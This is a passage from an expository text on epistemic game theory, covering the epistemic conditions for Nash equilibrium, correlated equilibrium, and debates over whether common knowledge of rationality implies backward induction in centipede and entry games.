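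Chicken shows why all three conditions matter. The crash described above is possible because the players don't know each other's conjectures. Suppose instead that they do know them, and that each is certain the other will be bold. Both then rationally choose to be cautious, but their conjectures (both bold) aren't an equilibrium. Ann knows that Bob expects her to be bold, but she may still expect him to be bold because she thinks he is irrational or would enjoy a crash. Mutual knowledge of rationality rules out the first explanation, and mutual knowledge of the payoffs rules out the second.

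Tan and Werlang had reached the same conclusion by assuming that all three things were common knowledge. Many game theorists believed that equilibrium depended on common knowledge in some way, and Aumann had written in 1987 that the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory. He and Brandenburger withdrew such claims in their 1995 paper.

However, the theorem guarantees only Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, suppose the entrant is certain that the incumbent's strategy is Fight, the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out, and both know this. Fight is then a best response, since it does not lower the incumbent's payoff if the entrant stays out. All the theorem's conditions hold, so they do not rule out empty threats.

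### What a mixed equilibrium means

On this reading, the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium describe what other players believe, and nobody has to randomise. In the earlier game where Ann hides a coin in one of two boxes, Bob opens the left box with probability ¼. Aumann and Brandenburger would interpret this as Ann's uncertainty about a definite choice Bob has made. This reading also explains why the ¼ makes Ann indifferent between the boxes. Bob thinks she might use either one, so both must be best responses to her conjecture.

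Harsanyi offered a related explanation in 1973. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood that only that player observes. Each player then has a definite best action in nearly every mood, but the other players can't predict it. For almost all mixed equilibria, the probabilities of the actions approach the equilibrium probabilities as the variations shrink to zero.

However, players' conjectures can form an equilibrium even when their actions do not. In Chicken, suppose each player thinks the other will be cautious with probability ⅔, and both know this. Each then expects a payoff of 8/3 from either action, so both can rationally be bold and crash, even though every condition of the theorem holds. An equilibrium in conjectures therefore predicts behaviour reliably only if each player has a single best response.

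### Three or more players

If Carol joins the game as a third player, Ann and Bob may have different conjectures about her, so no single strategy represents what they both expect. Carol may also think that Ann's and Bob's actions are correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they are independent. To deal with both problems, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players have a common prior and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge.

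One of their games shows what can otherwise go wrong. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann gets 1 if they match, and Bob gets 1 if they don't. Carol can take a safe payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which gives her 3 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails with equal probability. The bet then gives Carol 1.5 on average, so she takes the 2.

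Suppose instead that Carol thinks a match has probability ¾, while still thinking that each of the others is equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is now worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it. Ann and Bob expect her to bet, and each thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Everyone therefore agrees on the probabilities of each player's choices. The conjectures, the payoffs and everyone's rationality can all be common knowledge, but the conjectures still aren't an equilibrium, because Carol's bet is a best response only if the coins are correlated.

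A common prior excludes this. Consider the states in which the conjectures are common knowledge, and let *Q* be the prior probabilities of the players' actions given that one of those states holds. Ann's conjecture is the same in all of them, whichever action she chooses, so her action carries no information about the others' actions:

*Q*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *Q*(*a*) *Q*(*b*, *c*),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the actions of Ann, Bob and Carol. The same reasoning applies to Bob and Carol, so *Q*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *Q*(*a*) *Q*(*b*) *Q*(*c*). Everyone's conjecture comes from *Q*. They therefore agree about each player and treat the actions as independent, and the rest of the proof is the same as for two players.

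With three players, mutual knowledge of the conjectures isn't enough to guarantee an equilibrium, even with a common prior. Suppose Carol gets the same private hint in two situations, one with a match and the other, a third as likely, with a mismatch. Ann and Bob know which situation they are in, but Carol doesn't, so she thinks a match has probability ¾. Aumann and Brandenburger arrange several such situations so that, in one of them, everyone knows everyone's conjectures, but Carol isn't sure that the others know hers. She bets on a match, and the conjectures again aren't an equilibrium. Adding more situations gives examples with any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge.

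Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, weakened the requirements considerably by imposing them on only some pairs of players. The common prior remains controversial, which is one reason the survey chapter *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* finds justifications of this type unsatisfactory.

Common knowledge of rationality is also harder to avoid than it seems. Polak showed in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (1997) that Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply it in games of complete information, and returned to the subject in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1999). The reason is clearest when the conjectures are common knowledge, as in the theorem for three or more players. If the payoffs are common knowledge too, everyone can check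 that each action people consider possible is a best response to a publicly known conjecture, so there can be no doubts about rationality at any level. With two players, the conjectures need only be mutual knowledge, so doubts can remain at higher levels.

### Where correct conjectures could come from

The theorems assume that players know each other's conjectures but don't show how they could. This is a strong assumption in a one-shot game, where nobody sees the others' choices, let alone their beliefs. Tan and Werlang were among the first to raise the problem. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows his conjecture about her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this example.

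A more general answer is that people know from convention what to expect and what others expect of them, but only in familiar situations. Learning from experience also requires a recurring situation, and even then players may never settle on an equilibrium or find out whether their conjectures about off-path moves were right.

Players could also tell each other their plans. On a narrow road, a driver who says "I'll keep right" has no reason to lie. In Chicken, Ann prefers Bob to be cautious whatever she plans to do, so she has a reason to announce that she will be bold even if she plans to be cautious. Bob therefore learns little from her announcement.

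A mediator can raise each player's average payoff above the 8/3 of the mixed equilibrium. The mediator picks one of three combinations at random, with equal probabilities: both cautious, only Ann bold, or only Bob bold. The mediator then tells each player privately what to do. If Ann is told to be bold, she knows that Bob will be cautious, so she obeys and gets 4. If she is told to be cautious, Bob is equally likely to be cautious or bold, so she expects 2.5 from obeying and 2 from disobeying. The players never crash, and they average 3 each.

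This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. In 1987 he proved that players who share a common prior and are rational in every state must be in a correlated equilibrium. So a common prior and common knowledge of rationality together don't imply Nash equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games without knowledge of the opponent's rationality

In two-player zero-sum games, a player can justify an equilibrium strategy without conjectures about the opponent, because it guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. But a player who expects the opponent to make mistakes may expect to earn more from a different strategy. In the coin-hiding game, Bob's equilibrium strategy earns ¾ on average whichever box Ann picks. If he thinks that Ann picks a box by tossing a fair coin, he expects to earn 1.5 on average by always opening the left box.

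Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, offer a different justification for equilibrium play. They consider rules that say which actions are plausible for each player, both in the game itself and in every smaller game that results from deleting actions. A rule has to meet two conditions:

- *Rationality*: all of a player's plausible actions are best responses to one and the same belief about the opponent.
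- *Inheritance*: if we delete some implausible actions, the actions that were plausible remain plausible.

In generic zero-sum games, only one rule meets both conditions. It counts an action as plausible exactly when the game's unique Nash equilibrium gives it positive probability. (Generic here means, roughly, that the payoffs contain no special ties, which is a different condition from having different payoffs at every ending of a tree.)

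The coin-hiding game shows how the conditions work together. If opening the left box were Bob's only plausible action, Ann's plausible actions would have to remain plausible after we deleted his other action. But if Bob always opens the left box, Ann's only best response is to hide the coin on the right, so that would be her only plausible action. Opening the left box would then have to remain plausible for Bob after we deleted Ann's left box from the original game, even though the coin would certainly be on the right. This is a contradiction, and similar arguments rule out every other case in which a player has only one plausible action. Both boxes are therefore plausible for both players, as in the equilibrium.

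Without inheritance, a player could assume the opponent plays at random. Brandl and Brandt show that best responses to a uniform belief satisfy rationality but can violate inheritance. If we weaken rationality so that each plausible action may rest on a different belief, the largest rule that meets the conditions gives the rationalizable actions. Inheritance thus replaces common knowledge of rationality in the usual argument. It is still an assumption about shared understanding, and a player with good evidence that the opponent is naive has a reason to reject it.

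The result covers which actions players might use but not how often. In the coin-hiding game, it allows Bob to open the left box every time, since that box is plausible. Outside zero-sum games, several rules may meet the conditions. In a coordination game with two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium, three rules do. Brandl and Brandt give a game with a unique Nash equilibrium for which no rule meets them, because larger games that contain the same smaller game require incompatible answers in it. The analysis doesn't extend directly to three or more players, who may disagree about each other or expect correlated actions.

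The payoff tables of dynamic games usually contain many ties, because strategies that differ only off the path lead to the same ending, as Fight and Share do when the entrant stays out. For two-player games with ties, Brandl and Brandt prove a weaker result, that there is some Nash equilibrium whose actions are all plausible and to which every plausible action is a best response. In the entry game, a rule that counts only Out and Fight as plausible meets both conditions, so this result does not rule out the empty threat either.

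## Whether common knowledge of rationality justifies backward induction

If we look only at the tables for the entry game and the centipede game, common knowledge of rationality rules nothing out. Backward induction works on the tree, where we can ask whether each decision is rational. Common knowledge of rationality then seems to imply that the incumbent shares and that Ann stops at move 1. Game theorists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly because the reasoning depends on what players would do at nodes that rational players never reach.

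### How many levels of knowledge the argument uses

In the centipede game, backward induction assumes more about the players at early moves than at late ones.

| Move | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|
| 4 | Bob is rational |
| 3 | Ann is rational and knows that the assumption for move 4 holds |
| 2 | Bob is rational and knows that the assumptions for move 3 hold |
| 1 | Ann is rational and knows that the assumptions for move 2 hold |

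The last row, written out in full, includes the assumption that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob is rational at move 4, which is three levels of knowledge. The entry game needs one level, and a centipede with a hundred moves needs 99. A finite game therefore never needs the infinite hierarchy.

Bicchieri made this point in 1989, and she also argued that extra knowledge can do harm. With only the assumptions in the table, Bob can make sense of a pass at move 1. He knows that Ann will be rational at move 3, but he may not know whether she was rational at move 1, or whether she expected him to stop at move 2. If Bob also knows everything in the last row, which adds one more level of knowledge, he can work out that Ann will stop at move 1, so if she passes, something he supposedly knew is false.

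The assumptions in the table run in one direction only, from earlier players to later ones. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, call this pattern *forward knowledge of rationality*. Let Rᵢ be the event that player *i* is rational. For a player with nobody moving afterwards, the condition Qᵢ is just Rᵢ. For anyone else it is

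Qᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ Kᵢ(Qⱼ ∩ Qₖ ∩ …),

where *j*, *k*, … are the players who may move next. Backward induction follows if the condition holds for the first player.

This is weaker than common knowledge even in the entry game, because it doesn't require the incumbent to know that the entrant is rational.

Balkenborg and Winter also proved that any condition on knowledge and rationality that guarantees backward induction in every game with the same order of moves must imply forward knowledge, so forward knowledge is the weakest such condition. The same one-way chain is enough for knowledge of the payoffs, but Balkenborg and Winter left open whether a weaker condition on that knowledge would suffice.

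### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. He used states and partitions, as in his earlier work on common knowledge, and had each state specify a complete strategy for every player. A state therefore includes what Bob would do at move 2 even if Ann stops at move 1. Each player knows their own strategy, so it is the same in every state within a cell of their partition. The partitions represent what the players know at the start of play.

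Write uᵢᵛ(s) for the payoff that player *i* gets if play starts at node *v* and follows the strategies s. As Apt and Simon set out the definition, player *i* is rational at *v* unless, for some strategy tᵢ,

*i* knows that uᵢᵛ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢᵛ(s).

A player is irrational at a node only if he or she knows of a strategy that would do better from there onwards. This standard is lenient: if Ann doesn't know whether Bob would pass at move 2, she can rationally stop or pass at move 1, whatever probabilities she assigns to his choices. Anyone who meets the stricter standard of maximising expected payoff also meets this one, so the theorem covers those players too.

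The test is demanding because players must pass it at every one of their nodes, including those that play never reaches. Aumann calls this *substantive rationality*. *Material rationality* requires it only at the nodes that play does reach. The entry game shows why the difference matters. In a model with a single state, the entrant stays out and the incumbent's strategy is Fight. The entrant is rational, since In would give it -1. The incumbent is materially rational because it never moves. Material rationality is common knowledge because there is only one state, yet the entrant stays out. But the incumbent isn't substantively rational, because it knows that sharing would give it more at its own node.

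Aumann's theorem covers finite games with perfect information and no ties. If it is common knowledge in some state that all the players are substantively rational, then in that state they all have their backward induction strategies. Aumann proved it by working back from the last nodes:

- Suppose player *i* moves at a last decision node, and *i*'s strategy picks an action other than the best one. Since *i* knows this strategy, *i* also knows that the best action would pay more. That is irrational, so in every state where the players are rational, they choose the best action at the last nodes.
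- Now take an earlier node *v*, where player *i* moves. Suppose we have shown that whenever rationality is common knowledge, the players follow backward induction at all nodes after *v*. If rationality is common knowledge, *i* knows that it is. So *i* knows that everyone would follow backward induction after *v*.
- If *i*'s strategy picked a different action at *v*, *i* would know that the backward induction action gives a higher payoff. It is strictly higher because there are no ties. That would again be irrational, so *i* picks the backward induction action at *v*.

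Aumann's assumptions are consistent, because a model with one state, in which everyone has their backward induction strategy, satisfies them all. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* proves the theorem in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof, so the mathematics isn't in doubt. The dispute is over whether Aumann's model captures what rational players would think.

### What Bob should make of a pass

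Ann stops at move 1 because Bob would stop at move 2. But Bob only gets to move if Ann passes, and she never passes if rationality is common knowledge. So if Bob does have to choose, he has learned that at least one of the theorem's assumptions was false. He would have stopped because he expected Ann to be rational at move 3, and he now needs some other reason to expect this.

In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) describe two ways Bob could explain Ann's pass in a similar game. She may have made an irrational move, or she may doubt that he is rational and expects her to be rational. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't help him choose between these explanations, since both contradict it. But his best reply depends on which is true. If Ann is rational and was hoping that he would pass, she will stop at move 3, so he should stop at move 2. If she tends to pass, she may pass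 again. Let *r* be the probability that Bob assigns to Ann passing again. He gets 4 by stopping, and he expects 3(1 - *r*) + 6*r* = 3 + 3*r* from passing and then stopping at move 4. He should therefore pass if *r* is above one third.

Ann can anticipate this. If Bob would take a pass as a sign of irrationality and pass too, a rational Ann should pass at move 1 and stop at move 3, which gives her 4 instead of 2. Her pass is then not a sign of irrationality, so we can't assume at the outset that only an irrational Ann would pass. Whether a rational Ann would pass depends on how Bob would interpret the pass, and the assumption of common knowledge doesn't specify that.

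Several people developed versions of this objection and drew different conclusions. Binmore, who raised it in 1987, concluded that rational players need not keep to their backward induction strategies after somebody has deviated. Philip Reny argued that in many games rationality can't be common knowledge at every node, even if it is at the start. Kaushik Basu argued in 1990 that no definition of rationality for such games can satisfy a set of conditions that each look reasonable. Bicchieri regarded a theory that assumes common knowledge as self-refuting. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* puts Basu and Bicchieri among those who found the assumption problematic or inconsistent, and Binmore among those who thought the standard models leave something out.

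The objection doesn't work in the entry game, because after an unexpected entry the incumbent still compares 1 with -1, whatever it thinks of the entrant. In the centipede, Bob's best choice depends on a later move by Ann, who has just surprised him. If a third player, Carol, made move 3 instead, Bob would learn much less about that move from Ann's pass. Balkenborg and Winter assume that each player moves only once. They consider this a minor restriction, and in their mathematics it probably is, but it excludes the cases where the objection is most convincing.

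In a 1996 reply to Binmore, Aumann called the argument unsound. Under his theorem, if rationality is common knowledge at the start of play, Ann stops, so Bob never has to interpret a pass. If she passes, rationality wasn't common knowledge, and the theorem has no implications for what Bob does. The fact that a pass would show the theorem's assumption to be false is not an objection to the theorem.

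This successfully defends the theorem, but not everything people want to use it for. Ann's decision still depends on what Bob would do at move 2. Aumann's model includes that choice in the state and requires it to be rational given what Bob knows at the start. Critics asked whether we should judge it instead by what he would think after a pass. Aumann also didn't suggest that real players meet his assumption. According to Balkenborg and Winter, he had pointed out in 1992 that a small lack of common knowledge of rationality can lead to very different outcomes. Binmore later wrote in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that one can justify Aumann's claim by reinterpreting knowledge.

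### A proof for the centipede that ignores unreached nodes

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, avoids the problem for one family of games, which includes the four-move centipede used here. In these games, common knowledge of material rationality is enough to make Ann stop at move 1, even if we don't assume that anyone would be rational at a node that play never reaches.

Like the earlier argument about mixed-strategy equilibria of the centipede, the proof uses the furthest point that play can reach. Consider all the states in which it is common knowledge at the start that both players will be rational at every node that play reaches. Let *m* be the last move that play reaches in any of these states, and suppose that *m* isn't move 1.

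- In at least one of these states, play does reach *m*. The player at the move before, *m* - 1, must therefore have passed.
- That player knew from the start that play would not go beyond *m*, because it doesn't in any state where the assumption holds. So the player knew that after a pass, the other player would stop at *m*.
- In the centipede, a player who passes to someone who then stops gets 1 less than by stopping first. The pass was therefore irrational, and it happened at a node that play reached. This contradicts the assumption, so *m* must be move 1.

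For example, suppose that play sometimes reaches move 3 but never goes further. Then Bob passes at move 2 and gets 3, although he knows that he could have had 4 by stopping. If play sometimes reached move 4, Bob would stop there because he prefers 6 to 5, and Ann would have made the same mistake by passing at move 3.

This proof works from what must have happened before a given node, not from what would happen after it as backward induction does, so it doesn't have to consider how Bob would interpret a pass that Ann doesn't make. It shows that a pass at move 1 is incompatible with the assumption, but it doesn't give Ann a reason to stop, because whether stopping is better for her still depends on what Bob would do.

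The argument is specific to the centipede. It shows that play can't go on past move 1, and in the centipede the backward induction outcome is for play to end as early as possible. In the entry game, backward induction leads the entrant to go in, and an argument that play ends early can't establish that. The single-state model above shows that material rationality can be common knowledge in this game while the entrant stays out.

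Even in the centipede, the proof works only if we judge each choice by what the player knows when making it, including that play has reached that point. Aumann shows this with a game that ends after move 3. If Ann passes at move 3, she gets 3 and Bob gets 6. The other payoffs are the same as before. There are three states.

| State | Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Pass, then stop | Pass | Ann stops at move 3, payoffs (4,3) |
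| β | Stop, then pass | Pass | Ann stops at move 1, payoffs (2,1) |
| γ | Stop, then pass | Stop | Ann stops at move 1, payoffs (2,1) |

At the start, Ann can't tell β from γ, and Bob can't tell α from β. Suppose the true state is α. Bob passes at move 2 and gets 3, when stopping would have given him 4. But at the start he thinks the state may be β, where Ann would pass at move 3 and he would get 6. So he doesn't know at the start that stopping is better, and by that standard he is rational. Both players are materially rational by that standard in all three states, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet Ann passes at move 1 in α.

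If play reaches move 2, however, Bob can rule out β, because Ann stops at once in that state. He then knows that Ann is about to stop and that he is making a mistake. Judging players by what they know when they move excludes this case and is the more natural standard. Aumann's 1995 theorem holds under either standard, and he used knowledge at the start because it is simpler.

### Stalnaker's counterexample

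In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a round table on this subject at a 1998 conference. Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Both proofs were correct, though the two seemed to be using the same definitions.

Halpern explained the disagreement with a variant of Stalnaker's 1996 model, adapted to be as close as possible to Aumann's. In the game, Ann moves first, Bob second and Ann third. At each move, *down* ends the game and *across* continues it. Both players always get the same payoff.

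| How the game ends | Payoff for each player |
|---|---|
| Ann goes down at move 1 | 2 |
| Bob goes down at move 2 | 1 |
| Ann goes down at move 3 | 0 |
| Both go across throughout | 3 |

Backward induction is easy to apply here. Ann goes across at move 3 because she gets 3 rather than 0, so Bob goes across at move 2, and Ann therefore goes across at move 1. Pacuit and Roy set out the model's five states.

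| State | Ann at move 1 | Bob at move 2 | Ann at move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Down | Down | Across |
| w₂ | Across | Down | Across |
| w₃ | Across | Down | Down |
| w₄ | Across | Across | Across |
| w₅ | Across | Across | Down |

Ann always knows the true state. Bob does too, except that he can't tell w₂ from w₃. Let the true state be w₁. Neither player confuses it with any other state, so everything true in w₁ is common knowledge there.

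Ann goes down at move 1 in w₁, and the players get 2 each instead of 3. Stalnaker tests whether they are substantively rational by asking, for each node, what the player would do and think if play got there. For a node that play doesn't reach in w₁, we look at the nearest state in which it does.

- At move 1, Ann knows that Bob would go down at move 2, so she would get 1 by going across. Going down gives her 2, so it is rational.
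- For move 2, the nearest state is w₂. Bob can't tell it from w₃, where Ann would go down at move 3. Going across would give him 3 in one case and 0 in the other, and going down gives him 1. He doesn't know that across is better, so going down is rational. It even maximises his expected payoff if he gives w₃ a probability above two thirds.
- For move 3, the nearest state is w₄. Ann goes across there and gets 3 instead of 0, which is rational.

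Both players are therefore rational at every node in this sense, and this is common knowledge in w₁, but they don't follow backward induction. By Aumann's definition, however, Bob is not rational at move 2, because in w₁ he knows Ann's strategy is to go across at move 3, so he knows he would get 3 by going across. Aumann's assumption therefore fails in w₁, so w₁ doesn't contradict his theorem.

The example depends on Bob's change of mind. He starts out certain that Ann would go across at move 3, but if she surprised him by going across at move 1, he would no longer be certain. This would be an odd reaction in this game, because Ann gives up a sure payoff of 2 when she goes across at move 1. That makes sense only if she hopes for 3, which she can get only by going across at move 3 as well. The example is therefore an unlikely account of how two people would miss out on a shared prize, but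 it proves that rationality at every node isn't enough if players may draw any conclusion from a surprise.

### Two readings of "if play reached the node"

Halpern's model adds one element to Aumann's, a *selection function f*. For a state *w* and a node *v*, it gives the nearest state *f*(*w*, *v*) in which play reaches *v*. Halpern first requires three things of it:

- F1: Play does reach *v* in the state *f*(*w*, *v*).
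- F2: If play already reaches *v* in *w*, then *f*(*w*, *v*) is *w* itself.
- F3: The strategies in *f*(*w*, *v*) and *w* are the same from *v* onwards.

The five-state model satisfies all three. They limit how the players' strategies may change when we imagine that play has reached a different node, but not how their beliefs may change. Halpern's fourth condition covers beliefs:

- F4: If a player considers some state possible in *f*(*w*, *v*), then in *w* the player already considered possible a state with the same strategies from *v* onwards.

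Under F4, players who are surprised must still rule out any course of later play that they had previously ruled out. The five-state model violates F4 because in w₂ Bob considers it possible that Ann would go down at move 3, but in w₁ he had ruled this out.

Halpern proved that, with F4 added, common knowledge of Stalnaker's kind of rationality does imply backward induction. The proof uses an induction like Aumann's. Suppose the result holds at all nodes after *v*, but in some state *w* the strategy of player *i* picks the wrong action at *v*. By F3, it also picks the wrong action in *f*(*w*, *v*). For this to be rational, *i* must consider possible in *f*(*w*, *v*) some state where the wrong action is no worse than the right one. By F4, *i* considers possible in *w* a state with the same strategies from *v* onwards. But rationality is common knowledge in *w*, so everyone in that state would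 follow backward induction after *v*, which makes the wrong action strictly worse and gives a contradiction.

Aumann and Stalnaker both start from the idea that a player would act rationally if play reached a given node. Aumann takes this to mean that Bob's plan for move 2 is rational given what he actually knows, while Stalnaker takes it to mean that the plan would be rational given what Bob would believe if he reached move 2. The two definitions are equivalent when beliefs about later play stay fixed, and Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case of Halpern's in which those beliefs stay fixed.

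Whether to accept F4 depends on how we explain unexpected moves. Selten's trembling-hand approach gives it some support. If Ann passes by mistake, and her mistakes at different moves are independent, then Bob learns nothing about move 3 from her pass at move 1. He should still expect her to stop at move 3, so he should stop at move 2. This seems reasonable after one surprise. But in a centipede game with a hundred moves, Bob would have to attribute thirty passes in a row to thirty separate mistakes. By then he would have good reason to suspect that Ann is passing on purpose.

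Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, made a related criticism of Aumann's framework. A state in that framework lists what Bob would do at move 2, but doesn't connect this to what he would think if he got there. Samet's states specify only the actual course of play, and strategies come from the players' hypotheses, such as Ann's hypothesis that Bob would stop if she passed. For each possible event, the model specifies what each player thinks they would know if it occurred.

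In this model, common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply backward induction. An entrant that stays out because it supposes the incumbent would fight is rational, and the incumbent never acts, so neither player is irrational. To get backward induction, Samet replaces common knowledge with chains of hypotheses. In the centipede, Ann must suppose that if she passed, Bob would act rationally at move 2. She must also suppose that he would then suppose that if he passed too, she would act rationally at move 3, and so on. If such chains hold for every node, play follows the backward induction path.

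Samet also proved that under these conditions, the players suppose that if play left that path, not everyone would be rational. The critics were therefore right that a pass at move 1 would show that somebody was irrational. But this needn't undermine backward induction, because Bob can conclude that Ann was irrational at move 1 and still expect her to act rationally at move 3. Balkenborg and Winter suggest, similarly, that the contradictions come from players' knowledge about rationality at earlier nodes, which forward knowledge leaves out. Both results show only that Bob can keep expecting Ann to act rationally without contradicting himself, not that he has to.

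### What to check in a claim about backward induction

The best way to start assessing a paper's claim that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction is to check how the paper defines rationality. If the definition covers only the nodes that play reaches, the claim is false for games in general, as the entry game shows. It can still be true for the centipede game, but only if the definition refers to what players know when they choose. If the definition covers every node, the next thing to check is what it assumes about a player's beliefs at a node that play wasn't expected to reach.

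That assumption may be built into the model instead of stated as a condition like F4. If a model gives each player one partition and each state one strategy profile, with no rule for revising beliefs, then the rationality of every choice depends on what players know at the start. Beliefs about later play stay fixed because nothing in the model can change them. A paper that uses such a model should explain why fixed beliefs suit its players. This may be easy if every player moves only once, and harder if the same player has several chances to deviate.

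It also matters whether a paper assumes knowledge or belief. Knowledge can't be false, so if Bob knows at the start that Ann will stop, she does. If he only assigns probability 1 to her stopping, he may be wrong. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that with this kind of belief, players can reach outcomes other than the backward induction one, even if they start with common belief in rationality.

The conclusion may also be narrower than it looks. Aumann's 1995 theorem determines every player's action at every node, but his 1998 theorem determines only that Ann stops at once, not what Bob plans to do. Samet's result is also about the path of play. Most of these theorems exclude ties in payoffs. In the version of the entry game where the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and sharing, common knowledge of rationality doesn't determine whether the entrant goes in.

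## What players should believe after an unexpected move

Whether Ann should stop at move 1 of the centipede game depends on what Bob would believe if she passed. Aumann's theorem keeps his beliefs about later moves fixed, while Stalnaker's counterexample allows an unexpected move to change them in almost any way. Game theorists have since worked out what follows from more specific rules for revising beliefs. Under each of the three rules below, the players begin with common belief in everyone's rationality, but the rules differ in how much of that belief the players keep after an unexpected move.

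### Believing in rationality only at the start

Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1997, puts almost no limits on what players believe after a move to which they had given probability 0. They must still hold some belief and choose a best response to it. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will stop at move 1, and she passes. Ben-Porath lists three theories that Bob could adopt in such a game:

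- Ann is irrational and tosses a coin at each move.
- Ann is rational, but she thinks that Bob tosses a coin at each move.
- Ann is rational and thinks that Bob is too, but she expects him to react to her pass by adopting the coin-tossing theory about her.

Bob should pass if Ann will pass again with probability above 1/3. If Ann tosses coins, that probability is 1/2, so he should pass. If she thinks that Bob tosses coins, she will pass again at move 3, because she expects 4.5 from passing and gets 4 from stopping. Bob should then pass and collect 6. But if she is trying to exploit his reaction, she will stop at move 3, so he should stop at move 2. Ben-Porath doubts that any of these theories is clearly more plausible than the others.

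A rational Ann can therefore pass, hoping Bob will think she is choosing by coin toss and pass too. If he does, their rationality was common belief at the start, but Bob stopped believing Ann was rational after she passed at move 1.

Play can't go past move 3. Ann passes at move 1 only if she thinks Bob may pass at move 2, so his pass doesn't surprise her and she still believes he is rational. She therefore expects him to stop at move 4, so she stops at move 3.

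Ben-Porath's theorem gives a method for finding every outcome that is possible under this rule in games with perfect information and no ties. The analyst deletes all weakly dominated strategies once, and then keeps deleting strictly dominated ones. In the centipede, the first round removes Bob's plan to pass twice. The second removes Ann's plan to pass twice, which now does worse than a mixed strategy that stops at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise passes and stops at move 3. No further deletions are possible, so play can end at move 1, 2 or 3. In the entry game, the first round removes Fight and the second removes Out, so even this permissive rule excludes the empty threat.

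The rule's main attraction is that it assumes little about how people explain surprises, but its predictions are imprecise. They also depend on whether a player gave the surprising move probability 0 or just a tiny probability. If Bob had given Ann's pass even a one-in-a-million chance, he would update by Bayes' rule, keep his belief that she is rational, and stop at move 2. Ben-Porath notes that in his version of the game, Ann must stop at move 1 if she is certain that Bob gave her actual move some positive probability.

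*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022) tightens the method for games with more than two players by requiring players to have independent beliefs about different opponents. An unexpected move by Ann then gives Bob no reason to change his mind about Carol. This requirement does not specify how players explain a surprise.

### Believing in rationality from now on

Bob could instead treat Ann's pass as a mistake that has no bearing on what she will do next. Under *common belief in future rationality*, players always believe that the others will choose rationally now and at every later move, whatever they have done so far. They also always believe that the others believe this, and so on. After Ann passes, Bob still expects her to choose rationally at move 3 and to expect him to do the same at move 4. He therefore expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move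 2.

Perea's *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) reports that in generic games with perfect information this rule leads to the backward induction strategies, including at nodes that play never reaches. The rule resembles Balkenborg and Winter's forward knowledge of rationality. Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper reached a similar conclusion in 2009 by assuming that players' belief in rationality is stable, meaning that learning about earlier moves never overturns it.

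The rule avoids the contradiction that troubled critics of backward induction. Bob's beliefs are only about what comes next, so nothing Ann has done can refute them. He can even keep believing that she follows the same rule he does.

Allowing for small mistakes leads to the same strategies. Ben-Porath adds common belief that every outcome has some chance of occurring and that a mistake at any later node is always unlikely. No node is then a complete surprise, and backward induction follows. Bob may think that one mistake makes another more likely, as long as he still considers each further mistake very unlikely.

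For games with simultaneous moves, *Belief in the opponents' future rationality* (2014) describes a procedure called *backward dominance*. At each decision point, we delete every strategy that is strictly dominated there or at a later point, given the strategies the other players have left. We repeat this until we can't delete any more strategies. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result.

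However, the way the tree is drawn can affect which choices the rule allows. In one of Perea's examples, two players choose without seeing each other's choice. The rule allows the second player two choices if the tree shows that player moving after the first, but only one if it shows the moves as simultaneous. This happens because the rule restricts beliefs about present and future moves, but not about a past move that a player hasn't seen. It therefore makes sense to draw simultaneous moves as simultaneous.

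The rule's greater weakness is that it never lets players learn from what others have done. This matters most when a surprising move had an obvious purpose.

### Entering as a signal

Suppose Ann can accept or decline an evening out with Bob. If she declines, each gets a payoff of 2. If she accepts, each chooses the theatre or the cinema without knowing the other's choice.

| | Bob goes to the theatre | Bob goes to the cinema |
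|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the theatre | **3**, **1** | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to the cinema | 0, 0 | **1**, **3** |

This *exit game* has two pure subgame perfect equilibria. In one, Ann accepts and both go to the theatre. In the other, she declines because both would go to the cinema, where she would get only 1. (There is also a mixed equilibrium in the evening out, which would give her ¾, so she declines then too.)

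Suppose Bob expects Ann to decline, but she accepts. Going to the cinema would give her at most 1, and she has just turned down 2. Accepting makes sense only if she is going to the theatre and thinks the probability that Bob will go there is at least two thirds. If Bob believes she is rational, he should go to the theatre, where he gets 1 instead of 0. Ann can work this out in advance, so she accepts and gets 3.

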